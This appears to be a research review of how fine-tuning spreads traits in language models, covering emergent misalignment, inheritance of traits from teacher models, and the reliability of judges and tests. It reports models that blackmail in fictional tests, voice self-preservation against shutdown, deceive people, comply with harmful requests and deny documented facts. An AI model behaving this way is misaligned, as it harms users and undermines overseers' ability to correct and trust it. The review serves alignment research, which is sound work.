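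Drift also appeared inside the network. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a different Qwen base model, the experimenters measured how fine-tuning on each trait shifted the network's activity on neutral prompts. In all 276 pairs of traits, the two shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, and a component shared by all the traits made up about half the length of each shift. Even traits that ought to be opposites, such as caring about people and acquiring resources, did not produce opposite shifts. The shared component can't be a return to base-model behavior, because fine-tuning started from a base model. It may just be the difference between continuing text and answering questions.

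### Harmless traits with unwelcome effects

Training on some apparently harmless traits raised harmful ones in all three models. The figures below are averages across the models after fine-tuning. In the last row, unlike the others, a manner of speaking changed a social trait.

| Trait in the training data | Trait that changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
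| Cooperation | Complying with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Complying with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Ethics based on rules | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Ethics based on virtues | Spitefulness | +0.56 |
| Certainty | Agreeableness | −2.2 |

The first row fits the earlier finding by Chua and colleagues that models trained to claim consciousness express dislike of being shut down. The cooperation results are more surprising, because cooperative people tend to be kinder, but the models trained to be cooperative became less agreeable and less caring towards the user, each by 0.52.

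Drift may account for much of this. In the Qwen chat model, training on an average trait raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, about two thirds as much as training on cooperation did. It also lowered care for the user more than training on cooperation did. If the other two models drifted similarly, cooperation itself may have done little harm.

Training one trait often changed another much more than the reverse. Training spitefulness changed a model's style of reasoning far more than training that style changed its spitefulness. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training on narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. If two traits simply rose and fell together across characters, training either one should change the other by a similar amount. Forecasts based on this assumption had a correlation of only 0.18 with the results of fine-tuning,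 but 0.56 with those of reinforcement learning. This suggests that the asymmetry comes partly from the answers supplied in fine-tuning, and not only from links between traits in the model.

### Personality traits and the other five

Hunter and colleagues classify 19 of the 24 traits as personality-like. The other five are certainty, a taste for beauty, reasoning by probabilities and stakes, strict adherence to procedures, and compliance with harmful requests. If values spread through character, these five should have weaker or less orderly links to the 19.

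The results don't divide that way. Training on certainty changed agreeableness twice as much as training on claims of sentience changed self-preservation. The researchers also tested forecasts based on correlations between traits in people. They did badly for three of the five (correlations of 0.12 to 0.18) but worse for self-preservation, which is among the 19 (−0.14). They did well for compliance with harmful requests, as they did for narcissism and power-seeking. Hunter and colleagues do not compare the two groups' average spillover, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

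Among the 19 personality-like traits, three clusters recurred in all three models. The first groups narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy. The second contrasts agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness and spite. The third groups honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Self-preservation did not clearly belong to any of them. The analysis left out the other five traits, so it doesn't show whether certainty, for instance, would have joined a cluster.

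Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" mainly because of these clusters. They also call it "far from exhaustive", because it does not explain why the training method matters so much and because none of their forecasts was very accurate. Forecasts from human psychology correlated at 0.32 with the results of fine-tuning, and the models' forecasts of their own changes were worse.

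Outside entrants did no better in a contest that used some of the same data. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, reports a score of 0.36 for the best outside entry, or 0.28 if its blank cells count as forecasts of no change. An entry called PersonaAxes and a forecast based on simplicity, the main rival explanation for broad misalignment, tied for the lowest score at 0.19. A poor forecast does not refute the theory behind it, because the errors may come from converting the theory into hundreds of numbers.

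### Predicting one topic from another

Mukherjee and colleagues tested only two traits, unsafe advice and sycophancy, but on many topics and in five models. After converting rates to positions on the normal curve, they found that a trait's rate on the training topic and its rate on another topic fell along a straight line, even across training runs that differed in learning rate, length and amount of data.

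For example, a line might have an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.5. If 80% of answers on the training topic show the trait, that corresponds to 0.84 on the normal curve. Multiplying 0.84 by the slope and adding the intercept gives −0.08, which converts back to about 47% on the other topic. The table compares this line with a steeper one that has the same intercept.

| Rate on the training topic | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.5 | Rate elsewhere, slope 1 |
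|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 47% | 63% |
| 98% | 70% | 94% |

A steeper line means more spread only once the model has learned the trait well. At low rates it can mean less, so the slope alone doesn't measure how far a trait spreads.

This matters for unsafe advice, which gave shallower lines when training changed only the last three layers instead of the first three. To check whether the advice also spread less, Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs of the two kinds that had reached almost the same rate on the training topic. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the rate on other topics by a median of only 2 percentage points. Among pairs where both runs had reached at least 50% on the training topic, the median difference was 28 points.

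For sycophancy, which spread almost fully to new topics, the line had a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about 0. Slopes for unsafe advice were mostly lower and varied more. For spread from extreme sports to medicine, they ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 in four models and was only 0.16 in the fifth, an OLMo model. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. In the published examples of sycophancy training, on law and on medicine, the user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief, beginning "I believe that". The tests on other topics came from the same collection. If they share this form, the same strong cue was present on every topic, and the near-perfect spread across topics may depend on that cue, which the tests never removed. The questions for unsafe advice had no shared opening like this, and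 many of the test questions came from a different source.

The lines also predicted results for models not used to fit them. These predictions scored a median of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice on the usual measure of fit, where 1 is perfect. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. The measure divides the error by the variation in the results, so the same error gives a lower score when the results vary less.

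Another experiment compared unsafe advice with a skill. The researchers trained a Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on passages from other sources and in other languages. They scored the answers by their overlap with the correct words, without a judge. Training early layers again gave steeper lines than training late ones. In this respect, unsafe advice resembled reading comprehension and not sycophancy, the other value in the study.

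The effect of depth is hard to explain by where a network represents a bad character. When Mukherjee and colleagues steered the same Qwen model towards unsafe advice without training it, steering worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no steady trend from early to late layers.

### Traits that a model inherits from its teacher

Developers often train a new model on answers from an existing one, and the new model can pick up more than the answers were meant to teach. In an early version of their study, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary answers from three other models, without targeting any trait. Llama's traits moved towards the teacher's when the teacher was a Qwen model (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1 mini (0.71). With Nemotron as the teacher, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance.

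Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* similarly traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not to reinforcement learning. Removing training answers that show a bad trait works surprisingly poorly as a remedy. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigates why by following three traits that Gemini sometimes shows: doubting that the year is really 2026, blackmailing people in a fictional test, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

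The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained network behind Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of OLMo, an open model. The teacher that wrote the answers was Gemini 3.1 Pro in one version and a model from outside Google in others. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with the answers from OLMo's own training data. With the other teachers, the rates of both behaviors roughly followed the teacher's own rates. Negative emotion, by contrast, depended little on the teacher but fell when OLMo's prompts replaced Gemini's usual ones.

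The three traits would probably have behaved alike if the student had inferred from the answers that it was Gemini and adopted Gemini's whole character. They didn't, which Google DeepMind takes as evidence against a single "Gemini-ness" variable. The traits didn't divide by type either. Doubt about the date is a belief and blackmail reflects values, yet both followed the teacher, while distress, which is closer to temperament, did not.

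The researchers then changed only some of the answers. Date confusion depended mostly on 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and blackmail on 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The regression account would predict both results. The replacement answers are clean data that show the model what to do where the trait would otherwise appear. When the prompts are deleted, the model has no such examples, and the other answers from the same teacher determine what it does there.

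Blackmail came from more varied sources than date confusion did. It rose when Gemini supplied the answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, each of which at least one of the two models had refused. Of the changes the researchers tried, only those involving dates affected date confusion more than expected. This is some evidence that a value can spread from less closely related data than a belief can. However, the blackmail results were noisy, and the researchers suspect that the model treated the test as a drama because it had picked up a habit of role-playing.

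*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated parts of this with models that anyone can download. A Nemotron model blackmailed in 4.7% of tests before it was trained on answers from Google's Gemma, and in about 26% afterward. Deleting the role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26%, but using a model that rarely blackmails to rewrite the answers to those prompts cut it to 8.7%.

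This time, the student's negative emotion did depend on its teacher. A Qwen model that learned from Gemma's answers expressed more distress than one that learned from Llama's, even after a filter had removed every answer with a trace of negative emotion. A stricter filter, which removed about twice as many answers, barely reduced the effect. The prompts came from the same OLMo training data that Google DeepMind had used, but the student and teachers were different, so whether a student picks up a trait from its teacher probably doesn't depend on the trait alone.

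Conmy also tested whether the student was distressed because it identified as Gemma, which has a reputation for despair. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or its models stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it remained just as distressed.

Political beliefs also passed on. Conmy trained a small Llama model on answers from a Qwen model that often repeats Chinese state positions. Only 4 of the 20,000 training answers touched on sensitive subjects, and Conmy removed them. In a test on such subjects, the trained model still denied about 35% of the documented facts, up from about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers lowered the rate to about 5%.

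### No stable ranking of kinds

These experiments don't support any ranking of styles, facts, skills and values by how far they spread. Sycophancy spread to new topics more readily than unsafe advice did, but both are values, and the prompts may explain the difference. The 24 traits in the spillover matrix included no style as plain as writing in capitals, no implanted facts and no skills, so the matrix can't be used to rank values against these kinds of traits.

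Skills, like values and temperament, can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) gave a teacher model extra coding training, then trained other models on the teacher's decisions about unrelated matters. It reports that these models scored about 5 to 9 percentage points higher on a coding test than matched controls.

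A ranking of individual traits has slightly better support, since models that learn from the same examples change in similar ways. But the order partly depends on the training method, and developers can also deliberately change the links between traits. *Engineering the generalisation landscape of LLMs* describes attaching a small adapter that produces a trait, freezing it, and training the model underneath. This method linked a love of owls to the character that emerges from harmful training, so that training on different harmful datasets then brought out the love of owls too. It also weakened the link between narrow harmful data and broad misalignment. How far a value spreads when it is trained can therefore depend on what the model learned before that training.

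## How far the spread of values depends on how values are defined and tested

Traits are hard to rank by how far they spread, partly because a style, fact or skill usually gets one simple check, while a language model judges values and marks down anything it rates as misaligned, such as an insult, a lie, reckless advice or praise for a dictator. A sceptic could therefore argue that values only appear to spread further, because a test with many ways to fail will find some failure almost everywhere, even if no single fault spreads more than a style does.

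### Counting many faults at once

Suppose that training gives a model ten unrelated faults, each in 20% of answers with the cue and 5% without it. The leakage ratio for any one fault is 0.25. A judge that counts every answer with at least one fault will report a rate of

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

where p is the rate of each fault. That comes to 89% with the cue and 40% without it, for a ratio of 0.45. An answer with four faults counts only once, so the cued rate runs up against its ceiling while the uncued rate still has room to rise.

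Real faults tend to occur together, which weakens the effect. If all ten faults always appeared in the same answers, the ratio would stay at 0.25. The same problem can also affect styles. A judge that counted slang, lower case and emoji as one casual style would inflate that style's measured leakage.

The measured spread also depends on how serious a fault must be to count. The next table sorts 100 answers to the same open questions by their worst fault. The answers come from an invented model trained on harmful medical advice, with a tag on every question. Before training, the tag made no difference.

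| Worst fault in the answer | Before training | After training, with the tag | After training, without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| Reckless or misleading | 2 | 22 | 14 |
| Curt, overconfident or slanted | 8 | 18 | 29 |
| None | 90 | 30 | 54 |

A narrow definition of misalignment includes only openly harmful answers, an intermediate one adds reckless or misleading answers, and a broad one includes every fault.

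| Definition | Increase with the tag | Increase without the tag | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 30 points | 3 points | 0.10 |
| Middling | 50 points | 15 points | 0.30 |
| Broad | 60 points | 36 points | 0.60 |

Next to a style with a ratio of 0.3, this value leaks less, equally or twice as much, depending on the definition.

Some of the mild faults may not come from the harmful advice. Suppose that training on good medical advice under the same tag also raised the broad rate from 10% to 28%, whether or not the tag was present. Using 28% instead of 10% as the baseline leaves increases of 42 and 18 points, and the broad ratio falls to 0.43.

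Published definitions differ in similar ways. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) separates "egregious" answers, such as those that openly encourage harmful activities, from "subtle" ones, including those that are merely politically sensitive. Many researchers give their judge a prompt that favours a broad reading, because it describes the model as possibly harmful and instructs the judge not to miss any harmful cases.

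### How much published rates can move

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) re-scored existing answers to see how much the scoring method mattered. For a model trained on a legal dataset, the misalignment rate was 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned. Averaging all the scores the judge considered, weighted by their probabilities, gave 32.71% under either rule. For another model, changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02%.

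A small Llama model also gave some misaligned answers after training on harmless but odd data. The rate was 5.88% of coherent answers after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 4.52% after training on correct answers with a theme of excrement. A misalignment rate of around 5% after harmful training is therefore weak evidence that the harm in the data caused it.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked the eight standard questions after seeing results, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the misalignment rate was 6% instead of 20%. The leakage ratio might not fall as far, because the rate with a coding cue would probably be lower on those questions too. A change in scoring cancels out of the ratio if it changes the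 cued and uncued rates by the same factor. It doesn't cancel in the invented example, because mild faults are more common without the tag.

Some answers that judges mark as misaligned reflect a habit from the training data rather than a value. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, trained a small Qwen model on several ordinary datasets. After training on fiction, the model drifted into storytelling when asked serious questions, and the usual judge counted this as misalignment. The judge also counted answers written as database queries as misaligned. Another model told a user it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, probably out of ignorance. The measured rates of misalignment fell when Hao and Andrews described the training data to the judge and told it to count only a general change of character.

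Jan Betley, who worked on the original study of emergent misalignment, replied that this matters more for how strong the effect is in different models than for whether it exists. Comparing how much a value and a style leak is also a question of degree, so it needs the stricter scoring.

A single rate also does not show which values have changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tested 104 combinations of model and dataset on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, each with its own scoring rules. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible rise. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on the standard questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. The study had no training cue to remove, but the same problem would affect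 measures of leakage. Without their cues, one model might deceive people and another insult them, and both would get the same ratio.

### Directly trained and downstream traits

Experimenters directly train models to write in capital letters by putting capitals in the training replies, while broad misalignment is usually a downstream effect of training on replies that contain only insecure code or bad advice. In the 2026 discussion of *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché suggested that tying replies to a cue may weaken downstream traits first and have less effect on directly trained ones. This difference could explain why models inoculated against malice still wrote insecure code without the inoculation prompt but were no longer broadly misaligned.

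A threshold would make values look more confined to their cues than they are, a confound that works against the sceptic. Suppose that training moves a model's internal state by 1 unit with the cue and by 0.5 without it. A trait that appears in proportion to the movement has a leakage ratio of 0.5. If misalignment appears only in proportion to the movement beyond 0.4, its level is 0.6 with the cue and 0.1 without, and the ratio is 0.17.

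Downstream traits can also appear later in training than the task itself. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models at intervals while training them on insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 but was not yet significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. Misalignment eventually appeared in seven runs. By the last checkpoint before it appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task. If training stopped at that point, insecure code could spread beyond its training cue, but there would be no misalignment to measure.

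Riché proposed an experiment with three traits in the same data: a wanted trait, such as citing sources; an unwanted trait that the replies contain, such as bad medical advice; and a downstream trait, such as broad misalignment. Researchers would inoculate against each trait in turn and measure all three.

Some values in the earlier comparisons were not downstream. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained sycophancy and harmful advice as directly as capitals, yet these values persisted more than the styles did without the cue. Something other than being downstream must explain that gap, perhaps the single-subject tests for harmful advice.

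### Test prompts, ceilings and unusable answers

A trait will seem to spread further when the test resembles the training data. Li and colleagues wrote the same harmful content either as advice or as code and tested the trained models on ordinary open-ended questions. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. Most datasets of harmful advice look like ordinary chat, so chat-like tests favor them over number lists and program templates.

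Even meaningless changes to a test question can change a model's score. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of each standard question, in 200 different ways. Across these versions, a question's evil score varied by an average of 51.5 to 74.1 points out of 100, depending on which of the four models they tested. Removing a training tag also changes the prompt slightly, so researchers need to compare its effect with that of removing tags the model never trained on.

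Floors and ceilings distort the ratio as well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore divides each rise by the room available for it:

(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

The correction can change the leakage ratio a great deal. It raises the ratio from 0.24 to 1 for the malicious prompt tested by Zhao and colleagues, where acceptance of harmful requests started high and reached 100%. Neither figure is reliable, because a rate that has reached 100% can't show how much further the disposition has moved.

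Some answers don't show whether a model is misaligned. For example, a cue that resembles programming may lead a model to answer a question about its wishes with a program. Suppose that half of 100 cued answers are programs, 25 of the rest are misaligned, and the uncued rate of misalignment is 10%. If the programs count as harmless, the cued rate is 25% and the ratio of uncued to cued is 0.4. If the experimenters remove the programs, as Dubiński and colleagues did in several experiments, the cued rate is 50% and the ratio is 0.2. The speaker in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* describes base models that answered every question with code unless the question used a code template, so their misalignment on ordinary questions was unknown rather than zero.

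Incoherent answers raise the same problem. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the share of coherent answers from one Qwen model fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points across the datasets, and the misconduct scores covered only the coherent answers. In an experiment from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, steering an ordinary model hard enough made all of its coherent answers misaligned, but many of its answers were incoherent. The fine-tuned models in the same set of measurements stayed fully coherent, so this is not always a serious problem. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), the judge sets aside refusals and incoherent, satirical and off-topic answers before scoring the rest for severity.

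The test also has to give misconduct a chance to appear. Li and colleagues sampled 2,000 real chat prompts and had a model with an evil system prompt answer them. Only 822 drew a clearly evil answer. On the other prompts, even a malicious model may look harmless. Harmful requests can also be uninformative. *An Emergent Mirage* found no strong sign of misalignment on the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT in models that gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

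### Questionnaires about values

Questionnaires have the model pick from fixed options, so nobody has to judge its prose, but models can be sensitive to details that should not matter. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes moral-dilemma experiments in which GPT models responded as much to punctuation as to ethical principles. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites earlier studies that found low validity for a value test and low reliability for a morality questionnaire.

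Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured this kind of instability in 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model five different personas and varied the symbols for the answer options and the wording of the personas, instructions and questions, without changing the meaning. For many questions, these variations explained more of the differences between answers than the personas did, though personas made more difference in the larger models. The questionnaires measured personality, not values.

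Other studies are more favourable. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) found that answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3 met most of its criteria for validity and did better than those from earlier models. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), reports that values stay consistent when questions are paraphrased or translated, but that results from parallel versions of the same test agree poorly.

This kind of instability can affect results for any type of trait. It can make a value seem to spread beyond its cue, or seem confined to it, when the model is only reacting to the layout. Averaging over many wordings would reduce the problem, as would giving the untrained model the same questionnaire with and without the tag.

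### Insecure code, sycophancy, Spanish and honesty

Any ranking by kind also depends on how researchers classify individual traits, and several of the most studied ones could belong to two kinds.

Writing insecure code looks like a skill when experimenters measure progress on the coding task, as Schreiber and Goldstein did. But GPT-4o could write flawed programs before training, and training mainly made it write them unasked and without warning the user, which is closer to a value. In their replication with GPT-4o, deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 on their general alignment test. If insecure code is a skill, the inoculation results show a skill spreading more than a value, but if it is a value, they show one value spreading more than another.

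Sycophancy includes both praise, which can be just a style, and agreement with false claims, which puts the user's approval ahead of the truth. Test results can also depend on skill. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used greatest common divisor problems in which a model has to reject the user's wrong answer and supply the right one. Inoculation rarely produced such a correction. A model that cannot solve a problem may accept the wrong answer even if it is honest, so a fair test uses only problems that the model can solve when no user has suggested an answer.

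Speaking Spanish is a style if the model already knows Spanish, because training changes only when it uses the language, but a skill if the model has to learn the vocabulary and grammar. The models in *Inoculation Prompting* could already answer in Spanish on request, so the experiments that paired Spanish with capital letters compared two styles.

Honesty is the hardest to classify, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model with an implanted belief that cakes bake at 450°F is being honest when it recommends that temperature. *It's Just a Small Weapon* therefore counts lies only when someone pressures the model to state something it believes is false. A model might report its beliefs accurately in a quiz out of habit but lie when that would help it finish a task, so only a test that gives the model some reason to lie can distinguish this habit from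 a value.

Deception tests do not always meet this standard. Gupta and colleagues checked a benchmark of 150 scenarios and found that 27 had at least one version that left out the fact the model was supposed to be lying about. They also tested two classifiers designed to detect deception from a network's internal activity. The classifiers wrongly flagged sarcasm, games of "wrong answers only" and actors' lines as deception 87% to 100% of the time.

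### Results that survive stricter scoring

Judges are often more consistent than the threshold problem suggests. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) had GPT-4o and two other language models score the same answers. Each of the other two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with GPT-4o's. Their agreement with GPT-4o on which answers to call misaligned was 0.90 for one and 0.76 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), people checked 320 answers without knowing which experiment each came from. They agreed with 93% of the judge's verdicts that an answer was misaligned, but the judge had missed about 15% of the misaligned answers, so it undercounted them. Li and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.60 between a person's scores and their judge's.

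The direction of an effect is also more stable than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) varied the cutoff for misalignment between 20 and 40 on 509,453 scored answers. In more than 96% of comparisons, misalignment changed in the same direction regardless of the cutoff.

Emergent misalignment also persists under stricter tests, though it looks less widespread. Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 neutral sentence openings and subtracted the effect of training on secure code. GPT-4o still became more misaligned, but only 2 of 12 open models did in both training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* removed test items on the training topic and found that misalignment rose in seven of eight models, while its harmless control datasets had almost no effect. Hao and Andrews also found traces of misalignment after applying their stricter judge.

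These results counter the claim that broad misalignment is an illusion, but they measure how broad the misalignment is, not how much it leaks beyond the training cue. For leakage, comparisons within one trait are the most reliable. When a small amount of ordinary chat data nearly eliminates misalignment without the cue, a lenient judge can't explain the drop, because the same judge scored the answers before and after the change. A broad definition of misalignment would make such a low uncued rate harder to reach. When a style is compared with a value, however, differences in how the two are defined and judged could explain the result.

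### Narrowly trained models as stand-ins

The models may also be unrepresentative. Minder and colleagues examined 33 narrowly trained models, including some with implanted facts and some trained on harmful advice. They gave an AI agent information about how each model's internal activity on unrelated text differed from the original model's. The agent identified at least the general subject of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models. Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace.

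Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, in which the network keeps its training subject active whatever the input. If so, narrow training probably exaggerates leakage, especially when all the examples share a subject, as examples of harmful advice usually do. Adding unrelated web text equal to a tenth of the training data greatly weakened the trace, though in one Llama model it also weakened the implanted belief.

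Mixing in unrelated data complicates the comparison, because examples without the cue can also act as clean data. The same mixing may make a model more realistic and make it leak less. Researchers also disagree about whether to do it. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which studied models trained on medical questions, advises against mixing in chat data. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models with seven methods and found that the method strongly affected how easily researchers could read the trained behaviour from inside the network. Much of the variation remained after they allowed for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. A difference in leakage found with one training method may therefore disappear with another.

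### A matched test

A fair test would put all four kinds of trait under one cue and give each the same chance to show. For example, a model could act as a travel assistant. Each question would ask about the history of a certain bridge, request a price in an invented currency and list three hotels, one of which pays the assistant's owner a commission. Whenever the question carries a meaningless tag, the training reply would

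- use only lower case (a style);
- give a false opening year for the bridge (a fact);
- convert the price by a rule that the model did not know before (a skill);
- recommend the hotel that pays the commission, although another suits the user better (a value).

The paying hotel would change from question to question so that the model could not just memorise a name. Each trait would get a yes-or-no score, so no judge would need to assess the answer's general character. The model would answer the same questions with and without the tag, before and after training. One version of the training data would have no clean examples, and another would have equal numbers for each trait. Other models would each learn a single trait, in case traits in the same reply affect one another. A control model would train on ordinary replies under the same tag.

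Some traits would be easier to learn than others, so the experiment would compare checkpoints at which each trait appeared at the same rate with the tag present, say 80%. With 400 answers in each condition and no trace of the trait before training, a leakage ratio of 0.25 would have a margin of error of about 0.05. Results could vary by more than that between training runs, so the experiment would need several runs and several tags.

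Broader effects would need a separate score. Researchers could check whether the model that favours the paying hotel also lies about other products, and whether the model that writes in lower case also becomes more casual in other ways. They would need to test several traits of each kind, since individual styles and values vary so much. If the values leaked more than the styles at the same cued rate, neither the number of faults counted nor the strength of training could explain the gap. If the gap appeared only when a judge also counted rudeness, evasion and bad advice, the extra leakage would come from the scoring.
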